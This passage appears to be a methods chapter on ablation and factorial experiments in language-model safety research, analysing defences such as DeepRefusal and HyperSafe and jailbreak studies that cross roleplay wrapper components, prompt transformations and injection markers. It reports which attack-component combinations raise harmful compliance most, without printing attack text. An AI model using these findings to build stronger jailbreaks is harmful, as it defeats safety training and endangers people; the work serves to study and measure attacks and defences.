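Xie and colleagues also varied the probability of deleting the direction while keeping the interrupted-answer examples. As the probability rose from 0 to 0.5, the automated search's success rate fell from 50% to 2%, and the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 20% to 28.5%. Deleting the direction every time lowered the search's success rate to 0% but raised wrongful refusals to 49.5%. Varying this one setting was enough for the team to choose a sensible value for it.

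### HyperSafe and the instruction-following data

The third study removes categories of training data. Fine-tuning a safe model on an ordinary task, such as answering science questions, can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) repairs this with a small side network that uses the fine-tuned model's internal activity to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and triggers a refusal for the harmful ones. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates a side network for each new fine-tuned model. It learns from 18 examples, each pairing a model fine-tuned on a different dataset with a side network trained for that model.

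The team then retrained the hypernetwork without certain dataset categories and tested it on four fine-tuned models not used in its training. The harmful rate is the share of harmful prompts that still produced a harmful answer.

| Datasets removed | Datasets left | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.05% |
| Dialogue and chat | 16 | 0.05% |
| Mathematics and code | 15 | 0.08% |
| Question answering and reading | 15 | 0.15% |
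| Instruction-following | 12 | 4.88% |

Removing the instruction-following data raised the harmful rate almost a hundredfold. Aliev and colleagues conclude that this category is the most important one for safety and that the others are "dispensable". Each row estimates a simple effect, meaning the effect of one category when all the others are present. But removing the instruction-following data took out six datasets, while removing any other category took out two or three. In a separate test, performance held up with as many as four datasets missing and fell sharply beyond that. The jump to 4.88% might therefore come from losing instruction-following data, losing a third of the worked cases, or both.

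The word "dispensable" can also mislead, as the two filters showed. Each of the other categories can be dropped while the rest remain, but a developer could not necessarily drop all of them. The small differences between those rows don't mean much either. Each of the four models was given 700 harmful prompts, so 0.05% is one or two harmful answers in total and 0.15% is about four.

The hypernetwork learns from these datasets how fine-tuning changes a model, so the result provides little evidence about whether instruction-following data would make a chatbot's own safety training more effective.

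Another HyperSafe ablation shows why the table needs more than one outcome. Removing the part of the training objective that teaches the side network to let harmless prompts through lowered the harmful rate from 0.1% to 0.0%. It also lowered average accuracy on ordinary tasks from 61.6% to 48.9%, because the side network started blocking harmless prompts. If the table reported only the harmful rate, this component would look useless or slightly harmful.

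### What to put in a component's place

One answer to the placebo problem is a matched replacement, which lacks the property under study but is otherwise the same as the component it replaces.

| Component removed | What else the deletion changes | What the replacement should hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an attack prompt | Length, position of the request | Length, position, language and layout |
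| Category of training data | Amount and variety of data, length of training | Number of datasets and examples, total text, training steps |
| Part of a training objective | Strength of the remaining parts, total change to the model | Training prompts, number of updates, overall weight of the objective |
| Filter | How often the system refuses anything | Share of harmless requests refused |

The obvious control for HyperSafe is a hypernetwork trained on a collection that keeps all the instruction-following datasets but omits six others. A harmful rate that stayed near 0.05% would show that the category was responsible, while a rise to about 5% would point to the number of datasets. Because the datasets range from 500 to 52,000 examples, the team would have to match total size as well as number. They would also have to repeat the test with several different sets of six, in case one set included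 another important dataset.

OpenAI's matched pair already changes only one component. It compares safe-completion training with the same amount of refusal training. This is a much more demanding test than a comparison with a model that had no safety training, because almost any safety training beats none.

The choice between deleting a dataset and replacing it depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. A developer deciding whether to keep paying for a dataset should test deletion, because nothing will replace the dataset if the company drops it. The loss of volume is then part of the real effect. A researcher who wants to know whether the dataset's content matters needs to test replacement, which keeps the amount of data fixed. Running both tests, when the budget allows, separates the effect of the content from the effect of the amount.

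### When one change at a time is enough

One-at-a-time experiments answer some practical questions exactly. Suppose a company has chosen the full DeepRefusal recipe for Llama 3 and wants to know whether it can save effort by dropping the interrupted-answer examples. The relevant number is the leave-one-out effect, a 48-point rise in the automated search's success rate. The main effect, 30 points, averages in a recipe the company doesn't plan to use. Readers go wrong when they add leave-one-out effects together, apply them to a different recipe, or use them to justify removing two components at once.

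One-at-a-time experiments can also be a good way to search for a better recipe. In the adaptive version, the experimenter changes one component, keeps the change if the result improves, and then changes another component of the best recipe so far. If noise is small compared with the components' main effects, this method captures much of the available improvement on average. When interactions are fairly large, it tends to do better than the smallest fractional factorial designs, because it tests each change together with the changes that have already worked. On DeepRefusal's figures for the automated search, the adaptive method would go from 62% to 50% to 2%, whichever component came first.

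Noise can make this procedure fail. With 100 requests per model, the first step's gain of 12 points is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so a cautious developer might discard the component and never reach 2%. The result also depends on the starting point. If the developer starts with neither the detector nor the refusal rule, adding either one alone brings no improvement, so the procedure stops at 60%. If one is already in place, adding the other brings the rate to 10%. With the two filters, the procedure would reach 10% after adding one and reject the second because it brings no further improvement. The resulting recipe is as good as any by this measure, but the developer would wrongly conclude that the rejected filter is useless.

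The statistician Cuthbert Daniel also considered one-at-a-time plans efficient when random error is small compared with the expected main effects. He warned that interactions can bias the estimates of those effects, and showed how a few extra runs can separate main effects from interactions. In DeepRefusal's ablation table, for example, filling in the missing cells made it possible to measure an interaction instead of only a single leave-one-out effect.

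Changing one component at a time requires fewer combinations than a full factorial design, but not necessarily fewer runs, so the usual argument that it takes less work doesn't always hold. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs using simulated data on the distance at which a car's sensor detects another vehicle intruding into its lane. Four factors might affect this distance: the intruder's offset, its orientation, the car's own speed, and rain. The one-at-a-time design tests a baseline and four single changes 20 times each, or 100 runs in total, and detects the effects of offset and speed. The full factorial design tests all 16 combinations six times each, or 96 runs in total. It detects the same two effects, plus an effect of orientation and an interaction between orientation and speed, and its confidence intervals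 are about a third narrower.

The simulation's formula shows why the first design missed orientation. With each factor coded as −1 (low) or +1 (high), the detection distance is

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise,

where x₁ is offset, x₂ is orientation and x₃ is speed. At low speed, x₃ = −1 and the two orientation terms cancel, so turning the intruder changes nothing. At high speed they reinforce each other, and the same turn shortens the detection distance by 8 units. The one-at-a-time baseline was at low speed, the one setting where orientation has no effect. Real effects rarely cancel this neatly, but a partial cancellation could still hide one in the noise. The intervals are narrower because, as in IMPROVE-2, each main effect draws on all the data: it compares 48 runs with 48, while the one-at-a-time design compares 20 with 20.

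For attack prompts, a full factorial experiment is little more expensive than changing one component at a time, because a researcher can spread a fixed number of requests over 16 cells instead of five. For training recipes, the full factorial design means training 16 models instead of five. This is manageable for small models. DeepRefusal takes about 45 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, so 16 versions would take about 12 hours. For a model the size of GPT-5, even one additional training run is a serious expense, and a company may be willing to pay for only a single well-matched pair.

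## Experiments that cross the components of attack prompts

Attack prompts are cheap enough to test in every combination, and Chowdhury and colleagues did this for roleplay jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with a fictional setting but leave the request itself in plain view. They divided the surrounding text, which they call a wrapper, into three components:

- the persona (P), before the request, which gives the model a role and an assignment;
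- the scenario (S), around the request, which makes the request part of a situation;
- the closing instructions (U), after the request, which set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

The team wrote four wrappers and tested each in all eight combinations of its components, from the bare request to the full wrapper. They used 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. The request stayed the same across combinations, and the components that remained kept their wording and order. Language models labelled each answer as harmful compliance (including partial help), refusal, or other (safe discussion, irrelevant answers and empty ones).

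The team also wrote a benign counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and kind of output. Comparing a model's responses to the two separates the effect of harmfulness from the effect of topic or phrasing. It also shows whether the model still gives useful answers to harmless requests inside the same wrapper.

In an earlier comparison in the same paper, refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% on bare requests, depending on the model and benchmark, to 0–10.4% on requests with full wrappers. But for three of the four models, only the bare requests came with a standard system message, so the drop mixes the effect of roleplay with the effect of removing that message. In the factorial experiment, the team kept the system message the same in all eight cells.

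The table gives the factorial results in percentages, averaged equally over three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

| Components present | Harmful compliance | Other | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 8.1 | 78.0 |
| P | 17.7 | 9.0 | 73.3 |
| S | 19.3 | 16.7 | 64.0 |
| U | 26.4 | 9.0 | 64.6 |
| P and S | 50.5 | 25.8 | 23.6 |
| P and U | 50.9 | 8.8 | 40.3 |
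| S and U | 65.8 | 10.5 | 23.7 |
| P, S and U | 80.2 | 15.4 | 4.4 |

### Single components

The next table shows the effects in percentage points, calculated from these rounded rates. Some differ by a tenth of a point from the figures that Chowdhury and colleagues computed from the raw counts.

| | P | S | U | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in effect | 3.8 | 5.4 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 14.4 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 73.4 |
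| Main effect | 18.5 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 75.7 |

The full wrapper raises harmful compliance from 13.9% to 80.2%, or 66.3 points, and none of the three sums matches that figure.

The add-one-in effects show how dangerous each component looks to an evaluator who tests techniques one at a time. For the persona, the effect is 17.7 − 13.9 = 3.8 percentage points. The highest rate such a test could find is 26.4%, whereas the complete attack reaches 80.2%.

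The leave-one-out effects matter to a defender who can neutralise one component of the full attack. Neutralising either the scenario or the closing instructions would reduce harmful compliance to about 51%, and neutralising the persona would reduce it to 65.8%. The effects for the scenario and the closing instructions add up to 59 points, which happens to be close to the actual reduction from neutralising both, 80.2 − 17.7 = 62.5 points. The effects for all three components add up to 73.4 points, but neutralising all three would reduce compliance by only 66.3 points.

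The persona adds 3.8 points to the bare request, 31.2 when only the scenario is present, 24.5 when only the closing instructions are present, and 14.4 when both are. Its main effect is the average of these, 18.5 points. The persona has the largest effect when exactly one other component is present. Those two larger figures would not appear in a table that adds each component alone to the bare request or in one that removes each component alone from the full prompt.

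### Pairs and the three-way term

The interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions depends on whether the persona is present. Without the persona, the scenario adds 39.4 points when the closing instructions are included but only 5.4 when they are not, so the interaction is 39.4 − 5.4 = 34.0. With the persona, the scenario adds 29.3 points with the closing instructions and 32.8 without them, so the interaction is −3.5.

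| Pair | Interaction, third component absent | Interaction, third component present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and S | 27.4 | −10.1 | 8.7 |
| P and U | 20.7 | −16.8 | 2.0 |
| S and U | 34.0 | −3.5 | 15.3 |

Any two components strongly reinforce each other when the third is absent, but each slightly reduces the other's effect when the third is present.

The three-way term is how much a pair's interaction changes when the third component is added. For the scenario and the closing instructions it is −3.5 − 34.0 = −37.5, and the other two pairs give the same number. The term also measures how much better or worse the full combination does than its single components and pairs would predict. That prediction is the baseline plus the three add-one-in effects and the three interactions in the first column, or 13.9 + 21.7 + 82.1 = 117.7%. The observed rate is 80.2%, which is 37.5 points lower.

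Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, at least 17.7 points of the shortfall from 117.7% were inevitable. The remaining 19.8 points may or may not mean that the components have overlapping effects. That depends partly on the scale of measurement, since the same rates can give a different interaction in log-odds.

The persona and the closing instructions reinforce each other by 20.7 points in one setting of the third factor and undercut each other by 16.8 in the other. Yates's definition of a pairwise interaction, as Walwyn and colleagues explain, uses the average over the third factor. That average is only 2.0 points here, which on its own would suggest that the two barely interact.

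The three-way term also explains why the main effects add up to 75.7 instead of 66.3. In a two-by-two experiment, the main effects always sum to the combined effect, but with three components the sum differs from it by a quarter of the three-way term, here 9.4 points. Main effects therefore don't exactly divide the credit for a three-component attack among its components, which is one reason some researchers prefer Shapley values.

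Researchers define three-way interactions differently. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines one as the gap between the full combination and the baseline plus the one-at-a-time effects. On the roleplay figures, that gap is 80.2 − (13.9 + 21.7) = +44.6. It includes the pairwise interactions, so the same eight rates give either +44.6 or −37.5, depending on the definition. Experimenters can also choose among effects that each compare just two cells. Walwyn and colleagues count 28 of these in a three-factor experiment, of which only seven are independent.

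### Fewer refusals or more harmful answers

The apparent main active ingredient depends on how the outcome is measured. The closing instructions rank first in every row of the table of single effects, which counts harmful answers. If the outcome is instead the share of requests that the model does not refuse, the scenario has the largest main effect at 35.1 points, followed by the closing instructions at 26.5 and the persona at 22.2. The leave-one-out effects differ even more between the two measures. For harmful compliance, they were about 29 points for the scenario and 30 for the closing instructions, but for refusal they are 35.9 and 19.2.

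Prompts that combine the persona with the scenario and prompts that combine the scenario with the closing instructions have almost identical refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%, but harmful compliance is 50.5% for the first combination and 65.8% for the second. About a quarter of the answers to the first combination are neither refusals nor harmful. Plausibly, the scenario does more to stop the model from refusing, while the closing instructions do more to make the resulting answer harmful.

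An automated screen that only checks for refusal language would miss this. Chowdhury and colleagues used such a screen for three of the models in their earlier comparison and warn that it doesn't establish harmful compliance.

### What happens inside the models

The eight-cell table does not show the mechanism. To investigate it, Chowdhury and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on each harmful request with their activity on its benign counterpart, and measured how much of the difference remained when the wrapper was added. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as it is without a wrapper, and a score near 0 means little of it remains.

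On AdvBench, when roleplay overturned a refusal, the scores in the later layers of three models were 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself and 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. When a model refused despite the wrapper, the score at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The models' activity still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction is much weaker by the time the answer starts. Part of this pattern arises because the models process text from left to right, so closing instructions placed after the request can affect later activity but not the activity at the request.

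The team tested whether this later activity influences the answer by shifting it towards its average in prompts that lacked one component, while leaving the prompt itself unchanged. Without a persona, edits aimed at the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, and edits aimed at the closing instructions lowered it by 11 to 35. With the persona, the results were much less consistent. The scenario edit still lowered compliance by 68 points in Gemma but had essentially no effect in Qwen3 14B, a fourth model that the team added. A component's internal effect therefore depends on the other components in the prompt, as does its effect on behaviour.

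These edits are not a usable defence, because the scenario edit also raised refusal of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and by 87.4 in Gemma, which then refused almost nine in ten of them. The activity affects refusal in general, so changing it doesn't restore refusal of harmful requests alone.

More targeted edits in Llama replaced the output of three small parts of the network with their output from prompts without the scenario. This cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points and barely changed refusal of benign requests. However, there was little useful help for the edits to damage, because only 14.3% of answers to the wrapped benign prompts were useful before any edit, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

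The reverse edit had a weaker effect. Inserting the scenario's contribution where the scenario was absent raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. This resembles the gap between leave-one-out and add-one-in effects, since activity at these sites matters much more when the other conditions for the attack are in place. The team also tested whether these sites respond differently to acting out a scenario and analysing one. The results changed with the wording of the instructions, so what the sites do remains unclear.

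### Models, benchmarks and wrappers

The eight-cell table averages over benchmarks with very different results. On AdvBench, the full wrapper raised the three models' mean harmful compliance from 2.0% for bare requests to 89.4%. On HarmBench, the wrapper raised it from 25.9% to 71.0%. The total effect to divide among the components is therefore about 87 percentage points on AdvBench and 45 on HarmBench.

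Adding Qwen3 changed the size of some effects but not the pattern of the interactions. The effect of the closing instructions with the scenario present and no persona rose from 46.5 points in the three-model average to 53.7 in the four-model average, which implies about 75 points in Qwen3 alone. In the four-model average, the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions was 35.0 points without the persona (95% confidence interval 32.9 to 37.0) and −9.2 with it (−11.4 to −6.9). These intervals assume the judges' labels are correct, and enough errors among the doubtful labels could reverse the sign of either interaction.

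All four models are open and fairly small. The team also tried one full wrapper on Llama 3.1 70B, where it raised harmful compliance on AdvBench from 2.5% to 34.2%. On the same benchmark, the four smaller models averaged between 86% and 97% with full wrappers. The team tested no commercial system with its own filters, so the percentages don't show how vulnerable current chatbots are.

The four wrappers are also a small sample. The team wrote them all, using motifs from earlier jailbreaks. In the earlier comparison, models still refused 0% to 21% of requests under a full wrapper, depending on the wrapper and model. The main effects are averages over these four texts, so a persona written by someone else could work better or worse.

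### Whole segments as components

Each of the three components has several parts. The closing instructions contain a task, a set of rules and directions for the answer, and any of these might account for most of the instructions' effect. Removing the scenario also removes the quotation marks around the request. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute each effect only to the segment as a whole.

Splitting the closing instructions into three components would make five components in total and 32 cells. Testing every cell on one model, with the same requests and wrappers, would take 58,496 answers, as many as in the existing experiment on four models. A half-fraction design would test 16 cells and take 29,248 answers.

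*DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, has the same limitation in a simpler design. Refusal rates varied sharply among its seven ways of framing the request but less with the subject of the argument: across 80 claims, average refusal ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. The framings differ in role, output format and stated intent all at once, so the benchmark can show that framing matters, but finding out which part matters would require a factorial design.

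Prompt length could also explain the roleplay results, since Chowdhury and colleagues did not replace missing components with neutral text. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) controls for length in a related setting, where examples of harmful answers in a prompt can lead a model to misbehave on other questions. Results differed by 30 to 32 points depending on whether the same eight harmful answers were presented as demonstrations to follow or as documents by a third party. The researchers then crossed harmful content with a framing that invites the model to continue in the same way, using prompts of matched length. Harmful content was necessary for the misbehavior but not sufficient, and the extra text alone can't explain the result.

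Another factorial experiment crossed the source of the harmful text (the model's own earlier replies or the output of a software tool) with the continuation framing. The source mattered for some models but not others. A roleplay experiment could include the model as a factor and replace each removed component of the prompt with harmless text of equal length.

### Twelve transformations in both orders

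Extra components can also weaken an attack. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) examines prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the material a model processes to change its decision. An "enhanced" attack with two added markers was weaker than the plain version. To find the cause, the researchers set up a two-by-two design with each marker present or absent, on 510 cases with five calls per case in each cell. The two cells with a single marker can show whether one marker weakens the attack by itself or only the pair does.

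*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs on a much larger scale. Its components are transformations, such as translating or paraphrasing a request. A language model carries out the first transformation, and its output becomes the input for the second. The 12 transformations form 66 pairs, or 132 when order is counted. The team applied every ordered pair to 520 AdvBench requests and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model, all now several generations old.

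Most of the transformations were weak when used alone. Their average success rates were 14.8% on GPT-3.5, 11.9% on DeepSeek and 7.0% on GPT-4. One was far stronger than the rest, with success rates of 47% to 70%.

Combining transformations usually didn't help. Bugnot and colleagues counted a pair as successful if both transformations were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair had a higher success rate than either transformation alone. Between 5% and 14% of the ordered pairs met this standard, depending on the model, and no pair improved on both of its parts in all three models. Pairs that ended with the strongest transformation often beat the weaker one by a wide margin, but they did worse than the strongest transformation alone.

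This is less encouraging for attackers than the roleplay result, but the two experiments differ in more than their components. The roleplay segments come from wrappers whose author meant them to fit together, while Bugnot and colleagues paired every transformation with every other, whether or not the combination made sense. They also limited attacks to two steps and didn't let the attacker learn from failures. They describe their result as a lower bound on what combined attacks can do.

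Their standard also differs from a test for an interaction. In the first invented attack, if the effects of A and B had simply added up, the pair would have reached 13% and beaten both 8% and 10% without any interaction. Two transformations can also interact strongly and still succeed less often together than the better one does alone. Measuring the interaction requires the success rate of the bare request, which this comparison leaves out.

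### Checking the component as delivered

Some pairs failed because one of the transformations had disappeared from the prompt. When a transformation that scrambles characters came first, the next step often erased its traces or couldn't work on the result, and for many such pairs, none of the 520 prompts kept both transformations. At the other extreme, pairs that included one transformation that changes the argument instead of the format kept both in about 420 prompts on average. For the median pair tested on DeepSeek, only 134 of the 520 prompts contained both.

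Bugnot and colleagues used language-model classifiers to check the final prompt for each transformation. Without this check, an analyst would have recorded the erased transformations as present and blamed the low success rates on interference between two attacks, when the model had received only one. On 266 prompts that they had labelled by hand, the classifiers were right 91.7% of the time. If errors on the two transformations are independent, both labels are correct for about 84% of prompts.

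The team then discarded all pairs whose number of intact prompts was below the median. Roughly half of the pairs remained, which they take as a sign that persistence is far from guaranteed, but a cut at the median removes about half of the pairs whatever the data. The median is more informative, since it shows that in a typical pair on DeepSeek three-quarters of the prompts had lost at least one transformation.

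Bugnot and colleagues calculated a pair's success rate only on the prompts where both transformations survived, but compared it with each single transformation's rate on all 520 requests. This could bias the comparison, because the surviving prompts may come from requests that are easier to attack. Suppose a transformation succeeds on 12% of all requests but on 25% of the 130 where both transformations survive, and the pair succeeds on 20% of those 130. The pair would count as an improvement, 20% against 12%, even though it did worse than the single transformation on the same requests.

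Small samples add to the problem. With 134 prompts and a true success rate of 12%, the standard error is 2.8 points. A pair meets the standard if its rate is higher than its stronger member's by any margin, so a pair exactly as good as that member would pass about half the time. Some of the 5% to 14% are probably chance findings.

Clinical researchers face the same choice when they analyse patients either by the treatment they were assigned or by the treatment they received. An attacker who runs the two steps without checking the prompts gets the first kind of result, so the success rate over all 520 requests is the right measure of that threat. The rate on intact prompts is more informative about how two transformations work together, provided that every cell uses the same requests.

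Fixed passages of text, like those in the roleplay experiment, avoid the problem of erasure because the experimenter can verify that they are in the prompt. But including a passage doesn't guarantee that the model takes up the role, just as the lessons in the student depression trial didn't guarantee that students gained the skills. The benign counterparts would be convenient for checking this, because an answer to a harmless request shows whether the model has adopted the persona, while a refusal shows very little.

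### Order as a factor

Two transformations can be applied in either order, so the "both present" condition has two cells, A then B and B then A. The strongest transformation did worse when it came first than when it came second, so averaging the two orders would have understated the effect of one and overstated the effect of the other. Timm and colleagues account for this by defining a combined attack by both its techniques and their arrangement.

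Treating the order of components as a factor quickly increases the number of conditions. Three components have 8 combinations, or 16 if every order counts separately, and five components have 32 combinations, or 326 counting order. Many of these orders will make no sense, so a researcher can test only the few that an attacker would plausibly use. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the order at random within each cell, so that each component's effect is an average over orders.

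Chowdhury and colleagues kept the order of the components fixed, with the persona first and the closing instructions last. Their main effects and interactions therefore apply to that order and could change if the closing instructions came before the request.

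## Scale, judge error and sample size in the test for an interaction

An interaction is calculated from four success rates, so an error in any one of them causes an error in the interaction. Even if all four rates were measured without error, the interaction's size and sometimes its sign would depend on the scale. The largest pairwise interaction in the roleplay experiment was 34 percentage points, between the scenario and the closing instructions when the persona was absent. That figure depends on choices about scale, counting and labelling that the eight-cell table doesn't show.

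### Percentage points and log-odds

A success rate of 20% means one success for every four failures, or odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians often analyse yes-or-no outcomes in log-odds, partly because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, whereas percentages must lie between 0 and 100.

Suppose two components, E and F, each multiply the odds of success by 11, whatever else is in the prompt. A researcher tests them on two models and gets the following hypothetical results.

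| | Neither | E alone | F alone | Both | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-defended model** | 1% | 10% | 10% | 55% | +36 | 0 |
| **Weakly defended model** | 50% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 99.2% | −34.2 | 0 |

E and F don't interact in log-odds on either model, but in percentage points they have a large positive interaction on one model and a large negative interaction on the weak model. The negative interaction is a ceiling effect, because either component alone brings the weak model to 91.7% and the other can add at most 8.3 points.

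A floor has the same effect at the bottom of the scale. In the DeepRefusal experiment, when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, adding deletion to the interrupted-answer examples cut the success rate from 3.0% to 0.4%. The interaction is only −3.6 points, because deletion could lower a 3.0% success rate by at most 3 points. In log-odds it is −2.1, because deletion cut the odds of success almost eightfold when added to the examples and didn't help without them. The interaction matters only if a developer cares about the difference between 3.0% and 0.4%, as one who expects a million attempts would.

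The next table converts the roleplay interactions to log-odds, with P for the persona, S for the scenario and U for the closing instructions.

| Pair | Points, third component absent | Points, third present | Log-odds, third absent | Log-odds, third present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and S | 27.4 | −10.1 | 1.16 | −0.32 |
| P and U | 20.7 | −16.8 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| S and U | 34.0 | −3.5 | 1.29 | −0.19 |

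The persona multiplies the odds of harmful compliance by 1.3 on a bare request and by 4.3 when the scenario is present. The ratio of the two is 3.2, and its logarithm is the 1.16 in the table.

Every term has the same sign on both scales, which makes the pattern more believable. The three-way term is −1.48 in log-odds. On that scale, the single components and pairs predict 94.7% for the full wrapper, while in percentage points they predict an impossible 117.7%. The observed 80.2% is still lower than 94.7%, so the ceiling at 100% doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

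These log-odds are rough because they come from rates that pool three models and two benchmarks. Pooling doesn't distort the full wrapper's effect in percentage points, because the pooled effect is the average of its effects on the two benchmarks. In log-odds, those effects are 6.0 on AdvBench and 1.9 on HarmBench, which average 4.0, but the pooled rates give only 3.2. A better analysis would fit a logistic regression to the individual answers, with a separate baseline for each model and benchmark. But that regression has a problem too, because Qwen3 gave no harmful answers to the bare AdvBench requests, and the log-odds of a zero rate is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each cell, but then a single harmful answer among the 257 requests would move the log-odds by 1.1, about as much as the interactions in the table.

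There is even a scale on which the roleplay components don't interact. If the eight cells are scored 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12 in order of harmful compliance, the persona adds 3 in every setting, the scenario 4 and the closing instructions 5. Nobody would choose this scale in advance, since it treats the step from 13.9% to 17.7% as bigger than the step from 26.4% to 50.5%. But because such a scale exists, the claim that these components interact is incomplete unless it specifies a scale. Rescaling that keeps the rates in order can't remove an interaction in which a component helps an attack in one setting and hinders it in another, but the roleplay data contain no such reversals.

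For a defender, percentage points are usually the right scale because they reflect the number of harmful answers. Inferring a mechanism takes much more care, and a researcher doing so should at least check that the interaction has the same sign on both scales.

### Four standards for synergy

Researchers often call two components synergistic if the pair does better than expected, but they disagree about what to expect. Bugnot and colleagues expect a pair to do no better than its stronger member. The interactions so far are measured against additivity, which means the expected gain from a pair is the sum of its members' separate gains, either in points or in log-odds.

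Pharmacologists often use another standard, Bliss independence, which treats two drugs as independent causes of the same outcome. With a baseline rate p₀, it predicts

1 − p(both) = (1 − p(first)) × (1 − p(second)) / (1 − p₀).

Of the bare requests, 86.1% got no harmful answer. Adding the persona alone leaves 95.6% of those failures, and adding the scenario alone leaves 93.7%. If the two act independently, adding both should leave 89.6% of the failures, for a harmful compliance rate of 22.9%. The observed rate was 50.5%.

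| Pair | Stronger member alone | Additive in points | Bliss independence | Additive in log-odds | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and scenario | 19.3% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 24.2% | 50.5% |
| A and B (invented) | 10% | 13% | 12.8% | 15.5% | 60% |
| C and D (invented) | 57% | 107% | 79.6% | 96.9% | 60% |
| E and F on the well-defended model (invented) | 10% | 19% | 18.2% | 55% | 55% |

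The choice of standard hardly matters for the persona and the scenario, since every standard predicts less than half the observed rate. It matters a great deal for C and D, which are substitutes. The pair falls far short of three of the predictions, yet it would count as synergistic in the study of ordered pairs because 60% is more than 57%.

An attacker deciding whether a second technique is worth the effort only needs to know whether the pair works better than the stronger one alone. An evaluator who has tested components one at a time wants to know how much those results underestimate the combination, so additivity or Bliss independence is a more useful baseline.

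The Bliss independence formula can also mislead when requests differ in difficulty. If C and D succeed on the same easy requests and fail on the same hard ones, the pair's success rate will fall short of the predicted 79.6% even if neither component interferes with the other. A researcher can't distinguish this overlap from interference using pooled rates, but could do so by sending each request many times under each condition and applying the formula to each request separately.

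### A formula that measures something else

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* crosses three kinds of prompt constraint (output format, persona and urgency), each at three levels, and measures how many of 164 programming problems a model solves. Its "three-way interaction" is the total departure from additivity, including the pairwise interactions. This definition can change a conclusion, because the same formula gives +44.6 on the roleplay figures, where the three-way term alone is −37.5.

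In the code study, a negative total could mean that all three constraints together create a new problem, or only that two of them clash with or without the third. The 27 conditions include every pair of constraints, so the existing data are enough to separate these explanations.

The most striking figure is −12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with a JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The study equates this to about 20 additional failures per 164 problems, but that count is relative to the additive prediction of 85.4%. The model solved 120 problems (73.2%) with all three constraints and 121 (73.8%) with none, so a developer who used the combined prompt would have solved one fewer problem. The constraints' separate gains did not add up when combined, which is a real finding if it holds.

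The baseline has an outsized influence on this measure. Each single effect subtracts the baseline once, so in the final formula it counts twice:

total departure = all three − first alone − second alone − third alone + 2 × baseline.

The study reports that all eight combinations fell short of the additive prediction, but these results are not independent because they share a baseline. If GPT-4o-mini had solved three more problems at baseline, all eight of its reported interactions would have risen by 3.7 points, and their average would have moved from −7.6 to −3.9.

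The 100% ceiling also matters for the reasoning model o3-mini. It solved 59.8% of the problems at baseline, and each constraint alone added 20 to 30 points, so the additive prediction for three constraints would be about 120% or more. The study was right to leave o3-mini out of the interaction analysis.

### Success rates that count different things

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the population of harmful requests, the definition of a harmful answer, the conditions of the attack and the rule for combining attempts. They argue that a comparison is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the experiment measures them validly. Otherwise, it is like a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, and a larger sample wouldn't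 help.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sets out four ways to calculate the rate. Each can produce an interaction unrelated to how the components work together.

| Success rate | What counts | How it can create an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Every attempt counts separately | Some cells average over different wordings or requests |
| Any of N attempts | A request counts if at least one of N attempts works | Repeated attempts push high rates towards 100% |
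| Any variant | A request counts if at least one version of the attack works | Cells with more versions get more tries |
| Fixed query budget | A request counts if any attempt within the budget works | Budgets differ between cells, or a large budget pushes rates towards 100% |

The average is the safest of these for a factorial experiment if every cell uses the same requests and wordings. If a researcher keeps all four wordings of the persona when testing it alone but only the best two when combining it with the scenario, the combination will look stronger than it is.

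Counting a request as a success if any of N attempts succeeds can erase a large interaction. In the first invented attack, the rates were 5%, 8%, 10% and 60%, with an interaction of 47 points. If the attacker gets 20 independent attempts per request and all requests are equally hard, the rates become 64%, 81%, 88% and almost 100%, and the interaction becomes −5 points. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the change would usually be smaller, but two papers that tested the same components could still report interactions with opposite signs if they allowed different numbers of attempts.

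With the any-variant rule, even components that have no effect can seem to interact. Suppose every attempt succeeds 5% of the time, whatever the prompt contains. The bare request gets one attempt. The persona and the scenario each come in four versions, so each gets four attempts alone and the combination gets 16. The success rates will be 5%, 18.5%, 18.5% and 56%, which gives an interaction of 24 percentage points.

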